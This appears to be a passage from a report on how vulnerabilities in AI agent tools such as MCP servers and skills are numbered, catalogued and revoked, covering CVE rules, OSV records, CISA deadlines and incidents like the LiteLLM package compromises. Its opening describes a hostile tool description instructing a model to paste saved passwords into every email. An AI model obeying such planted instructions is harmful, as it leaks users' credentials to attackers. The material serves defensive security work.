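Cases where a model follows a hostile tool description are harder to classify. For example, one version of Letterbox has a description that includes an instruction to paste saved passwords into every email. That version is deliberately malicious, so it gets no CVE number. A researcher might instead report the scaffold, which passed untrusted instructions to the model and then carried out the resulting actions. The scaffold's maker could answer that MCP works this way by design and that the user chose to connect Letterbox.

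The CVE programme has no rule specifically about intended behaviour. If a supplier says that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but no rule makes a supplier's denial final. A finder whose claim the supplier denies has to use the programme's dispute procedure if the flaw is still private, while the decision passes to a Root if the flaw is public. A CNA that can't decide after an honest effort should assign a number anyway so that people can discuss the problem.

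Other rules favour the maker. CNAs should count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, especially surprising ones, but they may excuse defaults that are well documented and widely known. Bypassing an inherently imperfect defence generally doesn't count as a vulnerability. So a maker that plainly warns users about hostile descriptions, and admits that its filters miss some, has a reasonable argument for refusing a CVE number.

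If the researcher won the argument, somebody would still have to decide how many CVE numbers to assign. When several products are vulnerable because they follow the same specification, each faulty product gets its own number if the specification can be followed securely. Otherwise, a single number covers them all. It isn't obvious which rule applies here, because a scaffold can limit the damage by restricting what a tool may reach, but it can't guarantee that a model will ignore hostile text. A single number for all of MCP would match every scaffold on the market, so it wouldn't help the accounting firm decide which tool to remove.

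Li and Gao reported a related problem to Cursor. They connected two mail servers that each offered a tool called `send_email`. When the model called one server's tool, Cursor ran the other's. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour but classed it as a functional issue.

A scaffold sending a call to the wrong tool looks like a stronger candidate for a CVE identifier than a model obeying a tool's description, because the scaffold itself does something the model did not request. An attacker whose tool had the right name and position in the list might receive mail meant for a legitimate tool.

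#### What gets no number

The table applies the rules to the dangers described earlier. The answers marked "perhaps" and "probably not" are interpretations, and a CNA might disagree.

| Danger | CVE identifier? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tool | Yes | It has an exploitable weakness, whether or not a fix exists |
| Malicious tool | No | CNAs must not number deliberately malicious code |
| Turned tool | Perhaps | CNAs may number a product modified to become malicious |
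| Hijacked tool | Perhaps | The same rule applies, and fits better |
| Tool with changing content | Perhaps | Careless trust in an outside page could count as a weakness, but a publisher's own malice does not |
| Leaking service | Yes | Hosted services are eligible |
| Safe tools in a dangerous combination | Probably not | Each product works properly, and the user chose the combination |

Flaws in tools that were never publicly available, such as MCP servers that companies write for their own staff, should not get CVE numbers. Flaws in abandoned tools can still get numbers, and their records carry a warning that no fix is coming. CNAs must not assign numbers to flaws added on purpose for teaching. Several of the suspicious servers in Li and Gao's survey had such flaws, including one called "damn-vulnerable-MCP-server".

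A firm that waits for a CVE identifier before it removes a tool will therefore react to programming mistakes and miss most outright theft.

### What happens to reports about MCP servers

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collects 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source MCP servers. The team first searched for "MCP" in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of CVE records, in February 2026 and found 116 entries, 35 of which concerned open-source MCP servers. They also read the advisories and public discussion threads of 100 popular projects. The advisories repeated what was already in the database, but the threads yielded another 18 valid reports.

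The search found no entry for about a third of the flaws, though some may have had a record that didn't contain the word "MCP". But a report in a public thread is already a publication, and those 18 seem to have had little or no embargo.

Most of the flaws were familiar kinds of mistake. In 43 of the 53, input from outside reached a sensitive operation without proper checks, and 27 of these let an attacker run commands, as the Letterbox subject line did. The repairs changed an average of 204 lines across three or four files. Of the 41 flaws that maintainers had tried to fix, four were still exploitable. A fix to one server that converts web pages to text added a check against private network addresses, but a user soon pointed out that the check was minimal and that known ways around it still worked.

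Fixes took 37 days on average, and unfixed flaws had been open for an average of 92 days when the study ended. Shi and colleagues count from the earliest public report, so attackers could also have known about the flaws during this time. A few very slow cases may have raised the averages, and counting from a public report works much better for flaws that were reported in public than for those a maintainer fixed during an embargo. Despite these delays, Shi and colleagues judged that 33 of the 53 reports got high-priority treatment, and only three got no response.

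Registries may be harder to reach than maintainers. Li and Gao found that setup examples on the registry mcp.so exposed some server owners' access tokens, which an attacker could have used to change the servers. Several owners listed no contact details, so Li and Gao sent the registry a list of the affected servers but never got a reply. When they later collected the data again, they found only one token, which had expired. Somebody had evidently cleaned up, but Li and Gao could not tell who had done so or whether anyone had used the tokens first.

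The best evidence on servers already running on the internet comes from *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), which found 640 of them in July 2026 and tested 414. The tests produced 68 advisories, which Padilla filed through GitHub with a 90-day embargo. When Padilla wrote, 19 were public and 49 were still under embargo. Publication does not mean that all 19 flaws were fixed, because Padilla also published advisories when their embargo expired.

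Padilla had not yet calculated response rates, but early impressions were mixed. Some developers patched within 24 hours, others were silent for weeks, and some had abandoned code that was still running. Many were individuals with no security contact. Where private reporting was unavailable, Padilla posted in the repository instead, which gives up much of the secrecy an embargo is supposed to provide.

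Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. A notice may arrive after its server has disappeared, and the same faulty code may reappear at another address with nothing to connect it to the advisory. This makes fixes hard to check, since an unreachable server looks the same whether its owner repaired it, moved it or temporarily switched it off.

### Flaws found by AI and the wait for fixes

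These maintainers now face many more reports because AI models have become very good at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted over 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 as in the busiest month before Anthropic announced its Mythos model that April.

Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software and publishes a running count of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) lists the figures for November.

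| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reported flaws without a patch almost tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Over those months, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and they patched about three a day.

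Part of the gap is unavoidable, since maintainers who received a report in late October had little time to release a patch by 2 November. Some reports may also be wrong. Outside security firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers and warns that these may include false positives. The count covers all kinds of open-source software, so it doesn't measure agent tools separately.

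Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, about seven in ten, so unanswered reports explain only part of the backlog. Many maintainers seem to have read a report but not yet finished, or started, the repair. According to *About this dashboard*, Anthropic's teams consider both the severity of a flaw and the reports a maintainer already has before making contact. That should help, but it also means some known flaws take longer to reach anyone who could fix them.

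At the July forum, Stig Palmquist, who works with open-source Perl software, said that maintainers were getting more duplicate and false reports, and that long AI-written submissions made the real findings harder to assess. Other speakers said that obviously bad reports were giving way to polished ones that were still wrong and took longer to reject. AI can also help with repairs. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no changes. People still reviewed the fixes, and a large bank can pay for that review more easily than a volunteer can.

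### Changes to the CVE programme in 2026

In April, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's work on vulnerability response, said that AI companies should have a larger role in the CVE programme. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July. A CNA can assign CVE numbers to the flaws it finds without waiting for somebody else to process a request, provided that no other CNA has a better claim.

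The programme then announced a six-month trial for companies that use their own advanced models to find flaws. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires participants to provide reproducible evidence and have people validate the findings. They should propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainer has said it does not want one. They must not assign a CVE number if the supplier is a CNA. Otherwise, they must tell the supplier that it can choose its own CNA, and may assign and publish a number after 72 hours if nobody else has done so.

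Seventy-two hours is far shorter than the 37 days an average MCP fix took. Participants must also notify maintainers before publication and minimize avoidable exposure, so a company that published an unfixed flaw on the fourth day would have trouble defending its decision. Still, the document sets no minimum time for a repair, and a volunteer maintainer who takes a week's holiday could lose the choice of CNA.

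Small agent tools may not benefit much from the trial, because it favours widely used software and an MCP server with a few hundred users might not count. But the programme also recommends looking at products whose suppliers don't respond or have no CNA, which describes many MCP servers rather well.

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the July forum. Participants supported better data and clearer processes but reached no clear consensus on larger reforms. Daniel Larson of CISA told them that AI tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects that no CNA was obviously responsible for. These cases go to the CNAs of last resort, which have to rely on incomplete reports and on suppliers who are already overloaded.

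Congress may also change the programme. Cerkovnik is concerned that the AI trial may require programme leaders with AI expertise, and that narrow legal rules on board membership could make this harder (GovExec, 2026).

### Whether AI needs its own numbers

The gaps in the CVE rules are one reason to consider a separate scheme for AI. The AI Vulnerability Database, an open project that catalogues failures of AI models under its own identifiers, is a partial precedent. A scheme for agent tools could number malicious skills, hostile descriptions and dangerous combinations, which fit CVE badly. Its records could also include details that responders need, such as the web address of a server like Deadbugz or a fingerprint of an altered description.

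If AI flaws had their own numbering scheme alongside CVE, it would be hard to decide which flaws belonged in it. `mcp-remote` exists only to serve AI agents, but its flaw was a failure to check a web address, and most of the flaws that Shi and colleagues collected were just as ordinary. A finder might get two numbers for one flaw, or none because each scheme's coordinators thought it belonged to the other. Firms would have to watch both lists, and overworked maintainers would have to answer two sets of coordinators when duplicate reports are already one of their main complaints.

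Some critics of the present system object mainly to American control of it, which a separate AI scheme would not address. DIVD's *We have moved to ENISA as its Root CNA* explains why a Dutch group of vulnerability researchers left MITRE's supervision for that of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. It cites US budget cuts and the danger of relying on one organisation in one country. The group still assigns CVE identifiers. GCVE (2025), a parallel catalogue, lists the `mcp-remote` flaw as GCVE-0-2025-6514, which keeps the original number. Both arrangements spread control without requiring people to learn a second name for the same flaw.

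The case for separate numbers is much stronger for malicious tools than for AI products. OSV already lists malicious packages such as `postmark-mcp` under their own identifiers. Extending that practice to skills and hosted servers would cover the most serious dangers that CVE leaves out, and nobody would have to decide whether `mcp-remote` counts as an AI product.

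## Advisory databases and how a warning finds the affected agents

After Letterbox publishes an advisory about its subject-line flaw, the accounting firm still has to learn that the advisory concerns one of its tools. Many firms use a scanner instead of reading advisories one by one. A scanner is a program that compares published records with an inventory of the firm's software and raises an alert when an entry matches. Scanners handle ordinary packages well but often miss agent tools, either because the tool is not in the inventory or because the databases have no standard way to name it.

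### What a record contains

Many databases publish their records in a shared format called OSV, which Chang and Cox (2026), in *Open Source Vulnerability format*, define field by field. The public database of the same name collects records from GitHub, the Python Packaging Authority and others, according to OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source*. A record for the Letterbox flaw might look like this, with an invented package name and identifiers:

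```json
{
  "schema_version": "1.7.5",
  "id": "EXAMPLE-2026-17",
  "published": "2026-11-09T09:00:00Z",
  "modified": "2026-11-09T09:00:00Z",
  "aliases": ["CVE-2026-XXXXX"],
  "summary": "Letterbox runs commands hidden in an email's subject line",
  "affected": [
    {
      "package": {
        "ecosystem": "npm",
        "name": "letterbox-mcp",
        "purl": "pkg:npm/letterbox-mcp"
      },
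      "ranges": [
        {
          "type": "SEMVER",
          "events": [
            { "introduced": "1.2.0" },
            { "fixed": "1.4.1" }
          ]
        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The `aliases` field lists the same flaw's identifiers in other databases, which saves the firm from treating two records as two problems.

The scanner mainly needs the `affected` block. Its `ecosystem` entry gives the package's source, here npm. The format requires this entry because different packages can share a name. For example, `zlib` on npm and `zlib` on PyPI are different libraries. The `purl`, or package URL, combines the ecosystem and name in one standard string that other programs can also read.

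The scanner looks in the inventory for a package with that ecosystem and name, then goes through the events in order. Suppose the firm runs version 1.3.0. The scanner marks it as vulnerable because the flaw appeared in 1.2.0. The fix came only in 1.4.1, so the mark stays and the firm gets an alert. `SEMVER` sets the rule for ordering versions, under which 1.10.0 comes after 1.9.0.

If no fix exists, the person writing the record can leave out the `fixed` event, so that every version from 1.2.0 onwards counts as vulnerable, including versions that Letterbox has yet to release. Or they can add a `last_affected` event, which gives the newest version known to have the flaw, and the scanner will treat anything later as safe. Chang and Cox strongly recommend `fixed` where possible, because Letterbox might release a new version without repairing the flaw. A `fixed` event can also be wrong, because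 some repairs fail, as Shi and colleagues found with MCP servers.

### Flaws and malware

Databases can use the same format for malicious packages. GitHub's Advisory Database puts malware advisories in a separate category. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, maintains its own collection, *malicious packages*, which excludes vulnerability reports. It imports GitHub's malware records for npm, as well as several researchers' collections. Its identifiers begin with MAL, as in the record for `postmark-mcp`.

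The collection can also take in records automatically from organisations whose detections are rarely wrong. This spreads warnings quickly, but a mistaken record would lead firms to remove a healthy tool. The OSV format has a `withdrawn` field for retracting a record, which helps if the scanner fetches the record again.

The record for `postmark-mcp` has no `fixed` event, and neither does the record for an ordinary flaw that nobody has repaired, although the firm should respond to the two very differently. It might reasonably keep a flawed Letterbox for a week with tighter permissions, but it should remove a malicious Letterbox at once and replace the mailbox credential. Some firms may hide alerts that have no available fix, to spare their staff warnings they can do nothing about, and they could hide the most urgent alerts unless they make an exception for malware.

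### Where matching fails

Existing advisory databases cover some MCP servers. `mcp-server-git`, which lets agents work with code repositories, is a package on PyPI, and OSV's *Vulnerability Database* lists a flaw that allows an attacker to overwrite local files. GitHub published its record of the flaw on 17 December 2025. The matching record from Python's advisory database is dated 7 July 2026, so a scanner relying only on that database would probably have missed the flaw for more than six months.

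Even an advisory record that appears promptly is useful only if the firm's inventory lists `mcp-server-git`. Scanners commonly build inventories from dependency files, which list a software project's packages, but an MCP server often belongs to no project. Instead, a command in the scaffold's configuration downloads and starts the package when the agent needs it, so the main trace may be one line in a settings file on the bookkeeper's laptop.

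An inventory tool would have to read the settings of every scaffold on every computer. If the launch command names no version, the tool would also have to find out which version ran, and that version could change the next time the bookkeeper opened the program.

Hosted Letterbox is harder to match because the firm has no version to put in its inventory, and the OSV format has no ecosystem for web services in general. Most of the format's fields are optional, so somebody could still write a valid record that describes the danger in words. But the matching procedure uses only the `affected` block. If that block is missing, the scanner finds no match, just as it would for a safe tool.

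Dates could partly replace version numbers in advisories for hosted services, as CVE records already allow. If a record gave the dates on which Asana's server was exposing data, a customer could check whether its agents had connected during that time. The customer would need a log of past connections, because a list of the tools connected today would not show whether an agent had connected then.

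*Skills registry threat models* (2026) reports that no skills registry had a registered package-URL type in June, so scanners had no standard name to use when looking for a skill. Most skills come from git, the version-tracking system behind GitHub, and "version" tends to mean whatever the repository's main branch contains at the time. Few scaffolds record the exact state they fetched. Two employees who install the same skill a week apart may therefore have different instructions, and the inventory would not show the difference.

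A fingerprint of a skill's file would identify exact copies, but an attacker could change the fingerprint by rewording a harmful instruction without changing its effect. A name can also be an unreliable identifier. *Skills registry threat models* describes registries that hold a deleted skill's name for a fixed period, such as ninety days, and then release it. An old warning could then match a harmless skill from a new owner.

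Skills can also install ordinary packages, sometimes from several package stores. These packages do have standard names, so a scanner could match them if the inventory listed them. The registry's check is a poor substitute because it usually covers the skill's list of packages but not their contents.

### Whether any database covers agent tools

As of 24 April 2026, the OSV project's list of ecosystems, published as pkg.go.dev's *osvconstants* (2026), had 48 entries, none of them for MCP servers, skills or agent plugins. The closest entry was for extensions to Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, and OSV showed only 21 records under it.

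The entry for extensions is still a useful model. Each extension's name includes its publisher, and a record can add a marketplace's address to distinguish extensions that have the same name in different marketplaces. OSV also has an ecosystem for GitHub Actions, which are automated tasks, and names each one by its repository. Skills could probably combine the two naming methods. Hosted MCP servers would need a new method based on web addresses and dates.

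Skills also need a package-URL type. According to Package-URL's *PURL Types*, anyone can propose one by submitting a definition file and a test file. Agreeing on names may take longer, because one repository can contain dozens of skills and the same skill can appear in several catalogues. Someone would then have to write the advisory records.

A common package format would make inventories easier, because an inventory tool could read the same kind of file for every scaffold. *Agent Plugins*, a blog post, describes a draft standard that puts skills and MCP servers in one kind of package, and lists GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor among the standard's adopters. The standard has competitors, and according to the post, it is not yet clear which will win.

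Until then, firms can keep a software bill of materials, an inventory in a standard format that suppliers can also give to their customers. For the Letterbox package, it can record the package URL and exact version, which is all a scanner needs. CycloneDX, a widely used format for these inventories, can also list outside services with their web addresses and individual files with their fingerprints. The accounting firm could therefore record hosted Letterbox and every skill on its laptops today. No scanner would match those entries automatically, but if Letterbox sent a warning by email, the firm would know which computers to check.

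Several groups have started databases specifically for agents. *Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE) Records* covers MCP servers, skills, system prompts and plugins. Each of its 45 records describes a class of attack. The records may help someone design a scanner, but the firm can't use them to tell whether its copy of Letterbox is dangerous.

ZIRAN's *Skill CVE Database* has 15 entries about particular tools, including a tool that lets an agent run commands on its computer. ZIRAN counts the inherent risk of misuse as a vulnerability, so a tool can be listed even if it works as intended. The database's identifiers, such as CVE-AGENT-2026-001, are easy to confuse with official CVE numbers.

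GoPlus' *AgentGuard Advisor* is closer to what a firm needs, because it has numbered warnings about specific skills, plugins and MCP servers. These are in the same series as its warnings about phishing websites, and one entry covers two flaws that already had CVE numbers. A firm that followed all three databases would have three more sets of identifiers to reconcile.

### Which warnings come first

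Better matching would also produce more alerts, and firms already have too many. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports more than 100,000 newly recorded vulnerabilities by mid-November. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so a firm that could identify those flaws early could leave most of the others for later.

*AI vs package management*, a set of workshop slides from the Swedish university KTH, counts 343 CVE identifiers for the agent software OpenClaw, or 2.3 for every day since its launch. They made up over 1% of all CVE identifiers issued in 2026 up to that point. Only three were in categories for prompt injection, so a firm could follow OpenClaw's CVE records closely and learn very little about hostile instructions.

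#### NIST stops adding details to every record

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database. NIST used to aim to enrich every CVE record with a severity score, the type of weakness and a machine-readable list of affected products. It enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. In April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would enrich only the records it considered most important.

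NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* gives three ways for a flaw to qualify for priority enrichment. It can be on CISA's list of exploited flaws, in which case NIST aims to enrich the record within one business day. It can also qualify by affecting software that the federal government uses or "critical software", a category that includes programs with elevated privileges or direct access to computing resources. Other new records still enter the database, but with the lowest priority. NIST also moved its backlog of records from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

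An MCP server that can read a firm's files might count as critical software if the term is read broadly. NIST would still have to recognise it as such, and a small server has few users who could tell NIST that it qualifies. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment, but NIST promises only to schedule the work as resources allow.

A scanner that relies on NIST's product list could miss a flaw in an obscure MCP server even though the flaw has a CVE number. Scanners that use OSV or GitHub records can match a package by name and version without that list.

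CISA, which sponsors the CVE programme, wants better information in the records from the start. In its September 2025 plan, it put data quality ahead of further growth and called for minimum standards for records. This seems a better long-term solution than asking NIST to catch up, because the supplier usually knows which versions are affected, whereas NIST has to work it out from public documents.

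#### CISA's list and its deadlines

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive, *BOD 26-04*, that sets how quickly federal civilian agencies must fix a flaw. The deadline depends on whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether success gives the attacker total control of the machine.

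The four answers can combine in sixteen ways. Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, reproduces CISA's deadline for each, and they reduce to a fairly simple pattern:

| Number of "yes" answers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 if the two are automation and total control |
| One | 14 days if the flaw is on the list; 60 days if the machine is exposed or the attack is automatable; next major upgrade if the attacker gets total control |
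| None | Next major upgrade |

In the three-day cases where the flaw is on the list and gives total control, the agency must also look for signs that an attacker has already broken in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* says the accompanying guidance tells agencies to decide within two hours of the listing whether a flaw needs this treatment, collect evidence before patching, and begin containment between 6 and 24 hours after the listing. Investigators need that evidence, but an agent that is emailing salary data to a stranger could continue while they collect it.

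The directive binds private contractors only where their contracts require it, although CISA encourages everyone to adopt the same approach. The accounting firm could use its deadlines as a starting point, but they suit some kinds of agent software much better than others.

For example, in May 2025 CISA added a flaw in Langflow, an open-source program for building agents, to the list. The flaw let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it, which is the kind of attack the question about public exposure is meant to address.

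`mcp-remote` doesn't fit well, because it runs on a user's own computer, which strangers normally can't reach from the internet. In 2025, CISA knew of no exploitation of the flaw but judged that a successful attack would give the attacker total control. If that assessment still held, an agency's deadline would depend on whether attackers could automate the attack. If they could, the agency would have 60 days to fix the flaw. Otherwise, it could wait for the next major upgrade, despite the flaw's very high severity score.

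The directive counts a machine as publicly exposed if outsiders can reach it. But an agent on a laptop reads web pages, opens email and connects to remote servers, so hostile text can reach the agent even if outsiders can't reach the laptop. A firm that uses CISA's deadlines should probably count any agent that reads outside content as exposed. For `mcp-remote`, that would shorten the deadline to 3 days if attackers could automate the attack and 14 days if they could not.

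The list also covers only flaws with CVE identifiers, so a malicious skill without one can't be listed, however many people it has harmed.

### Whether better databases would be enough

Better databases would have helped in some of the incidents described earlier. OSV's malware record for `postmark-mcp` appeared the day after Koi's report. A scanner that had read the settings on each laptop could have matched the package to that record and shown users why it had vanished from npm. The same scanner would have had no standard record to match for a malicious skill. Adding an ecosystem for skills and building inventories from scaffold settings would close much of that gap with modest effort.

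The main objection to relying on advisories is that they alert people but don't stop the tool. Somebody at the firm has to read the alert, believe it and remove the tool, and until then the agent can keep calling it. The agent won't receive the alert unless someone has built a way to pass it on. OSV's record for `postmark-mcp` came out on a Friday. A firm whose staff next read their alerts on Monday could have sent the thief copies of its email all weekend, even though the record was correct and exactly matched the package the firm had installed.

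This objection seems decisive against relying on databases alone, but they are still useful. A scaffold has to identify a dangerous tool before it can block it, and a shared record is a good way to do that. The scaffold could check for a malware record before starting each tool and refuse to start any that matched. A mistaken record would then cut off a working tool for everyone, but that risk looks worth taking for malware because the usual advice is to remove the tool anyway.

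Automatic refusal makes less sense for ordinary flaws, many of which attackers never exploit. OpenClaw was receiving more than two new CVE identifiers a day, so automatic refusal might have repeatedly stopped it from working until users installed the latest version, and some of those forced updates would have added little protection.

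## Revocation at the registry

A registry can act before anyone at the accounting firm has read an alert. If npm withdraws the Letterbox package, people who have never heard of the danger can no longer download it from npm. Registry revocation means that a registry stops supplying a tool it used to supply. Registries can also take milder steps, and the names for all of these are easy to confuse:

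| Step | Effect on new users | Can the registry undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecating | They see a warning but can still install the tool | Yes |
| Delisting | They can't find the tool by searching, but may be able to install it by name or address | Yes |
| Quarantining | They can't install the tool while the registry investigates | Yes |
| Deleting | They can't install the tool, because the registry no longer has it | Rarely |

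None of these steps removes a copy that somebody has already installed, which is why deleting `postmark-mcp` from npm did not stop it.

### The official MCP Registry

The official MCP Registry holds no code, so its moderators can only change the entry that points to a program. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, they remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they don't remove servers for having security vulnerabilities. Letterbox would therefore stay listed even if attackers were exploiting its subject-line flaw.

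This rule makes some sense, because new users need a listing to find the corrected version. But the rule works badly for abandoned servers.

Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* directs people to report a malicious server first to the package registry that holds the code and then in a public issue on GitHub. If the moderators agree, they set the server's entry to "deleted". The entry normally stays available to other programs, so they can detect that the server was removed rather than missed in copying.

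Those other programs matter because many people use marketplaces that copy the registry's data. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* suggests that marketplaces fetch the data about once an hour. It recommends that they keep each server's status up to date, but lets them decide whether to remove deleted servers. A marketplace that follows this advice could still offer a malicious server for an hour after the moderators act, and one that never updates its copy could offer it indefinitely.

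The policy seems to have changed little since the registry opened as a preview in September 2025. At launch, Model Context Protocol (2025) said that community members could flag bad servers, which maintainers could then block and remove. In July 2026 the policy page still described the registry as a preview and told users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". In November, Model Context Protocol still listed a stable first version of the registry's programming interface as a goal.

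#### An early warning about slow copies

An engineer who worked on two other software registries, NuGet and the Visual Studio Marketplace, raised the problem of copying in a 2025 GitHub discussion, *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*. The engineer assumed that a deleted server would disappear from the registry's list and that each marketplace would have to notice it was missing. Marketplaces would need to check often, and the registry could do nothing if a slow one delayed a takedown. The engineer also asked for a public log of deletions.

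A maintainer replied that npm, PyPI and similar registries were responsible for removing the code because they held it, but acknowledged that this view might be naive. The maintainer agreed that the MCP Registry probably needed its own way to remove servers. The project had no long-term operational staff, so the maintainer hoped for something automated or community-run.

Relying on npm works for the Letterbox package because, once npm removes it, an out-of-date listing leads only to a failed installation, which is annoying but safe. It doesn't work for hosted Letterbox, because that listing contains a web address. There is no package to remove, so an out-of-date listing would send new customers to the attacker. Deadbugz was a hosted server of this kind.

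#### The status field

In February 2026 the registry's developers gave publishers a way to change the status of their own servers. Anyone with permission to publish a server can now mark one version, or all of them, as active, deprecated or deleted, and add a message of up to 500 characters. Letterbox could use this to warn people about its flawed versions:

```json
{
  "status": "deprecated",
  "statusChangedAt": "2026-11-09T09:00:00Z",
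  "statusMessage": "Runs commands hidden in subject lines. Install 1.4.1."
}
```

This partly makes up for the moderators' refusal to act on vulnerabilities, if the publisher is honest and still around. The change also dealt with part of the engineer's complaint. The ordinary list hides deleted servers, but a marketplace can now find them by requesting everything changed since its last visit, though it still has to make that request.

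The same change made "deleted" harder to interpret. The status used to suggest that moderators had found malware, spam or something illegal, but now it may mean that an honest publisher has retired a product. The message is free text, so a program can't reliably determine the reason from it. If a scaffold disconnects every deleted server, people will lose harmless old tools, but ignoring the status would leave malware connected. A short list of standard reasons would solve this. It is also unclear whether a publisher can reactivate an entry that moderators deleted. If so, that would be a serious weakness.

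Moderators may also have to find several entries. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* describes a catalogue full of duplicates, many of them created by publishers' automated release systems, and warns that look-alike names remain possible.

### Package registries and quarantine

npm and PyPI hold the code itself, so when they take a package down, new downloads stop no matter which marketplace people came from. The drawback of deletion is that it is hard to reverse. PyPI's administrators used to have little else, and a wrong decision could badly disrupt an honest project.

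PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes quarantine, which PyPI began using that August. Nobody can install a quarantined project with the usual tools, and its owner can't change it. PyPI's older practice of "yanking" a release leaves the release installable. An administrator can later restore a quarantined project or delete it. By the end of December, administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and restored one, whose owner had broken a rule against disguised code and then fixed the violation. They removed all the others, which suggests that they rarely quarantined a harmless project.

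Quarantine covers a whole project, including its safe versions. PyPI considered quarantining single releases but put this off because bad releases in established projects were rare. They have since become less rare. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of `mistralai`, a package for using Mistral AI's models, and PyPI quarantined the entire project, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*. Blocking the safe versions for a few hours is probably acceptable, though an agent that reinstalls its packages every time it starts might stop working.

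#### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets software call many companies' models in a single format. Firms often run it as a shared gateway that stores their keys for all of those models, which makes it valuable to a thief. On 24 March 2026, attackers used a stolen access token to publish two versions that collected credentials from any machine that installed them. They did the same to another package, `telnyx`. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the times:

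| | LiteLLM | telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total exposure | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions. The company's own account, *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), puts the exposure at only about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports an outside estimate of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably better, because it received the uploads and imposed the quarantine.

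More than half of the exposure came before anyone had reported the malware. Assuming a steady download rate, people would still have downloaded it about 60,000 times if PyPI had quarantined LiteLLM as soon as the first report arrived. Acting faster on reports would reduce exposure, but only earlier detection could have prevented those downloads.

PyPI quarantined `telnyx` automatically. Reports from a group of trusted researchers carry extra weight there, and enough of them trigger a quarantine without an administrator. The `telnyx` quarantine still took longer after the first report than the LiteLLM quarantine did. Two cases are too few to show that automation is slower, but the automated system has to wait for enough reports before it acts. Its main advantage is that it works at night and at weekends.

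PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version. Like Tenable, it recommends waiting a few days before installing a new version, which a "cooldown" setting in the installer can enforce. PyPI quarantined all the malicious releases in the table within four hours, so a three-day cooldown would have kept them out. Cooldowns make registry revocation much more useful because the registry can revoke a malicious release before most users are exposed to it. They also delay security fixes, although two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, exempt those by default.

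#### LiteLLM again in October

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. According to LiteLLM (2026), that process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October, so a user who checked the signature would have found it valid. Martin (2026) explains in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the attackers got in with a key the company had accidentally published in May. The company removed the exposed file at the time but did not revoke the key.

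This time LiteLLM was also on Docker registries, which supply complete, ready-to-run copies of programs. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) gives the hours during which each source was dangerous:

| Source | Dangerous period, 21 October (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39 to 13:23 | 1 h 44 min |
| Docker registries | 11:46 to 14:20 | 2 h 34 min |

People could still download the same malware from Docker for 57 minutes after the package was removed from PyPI. The Docker tags for the latest and main stable versions both pointed to it. Someone had to remove it from each place separately.

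The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package. Martin reports that the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. Neither takedown could cancel those credentials or clean an infected machine. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on such a machine the malware ran every time any Python program started.

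### What ClawHub changed

ClawHub did very little screening at first and added much more after the malicious uploads of early 2026. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that in February it started checking every new skill with VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub automatically approves a skill if the scan finds it benign, adds a warning if it looks suspicious and blocks downloads at once if it looks malicious. It also rescans every active skill daily. The daily scan should catch a skill whose files turn malicious, but AIR's skill would probably have passed, because only the outside page changed.

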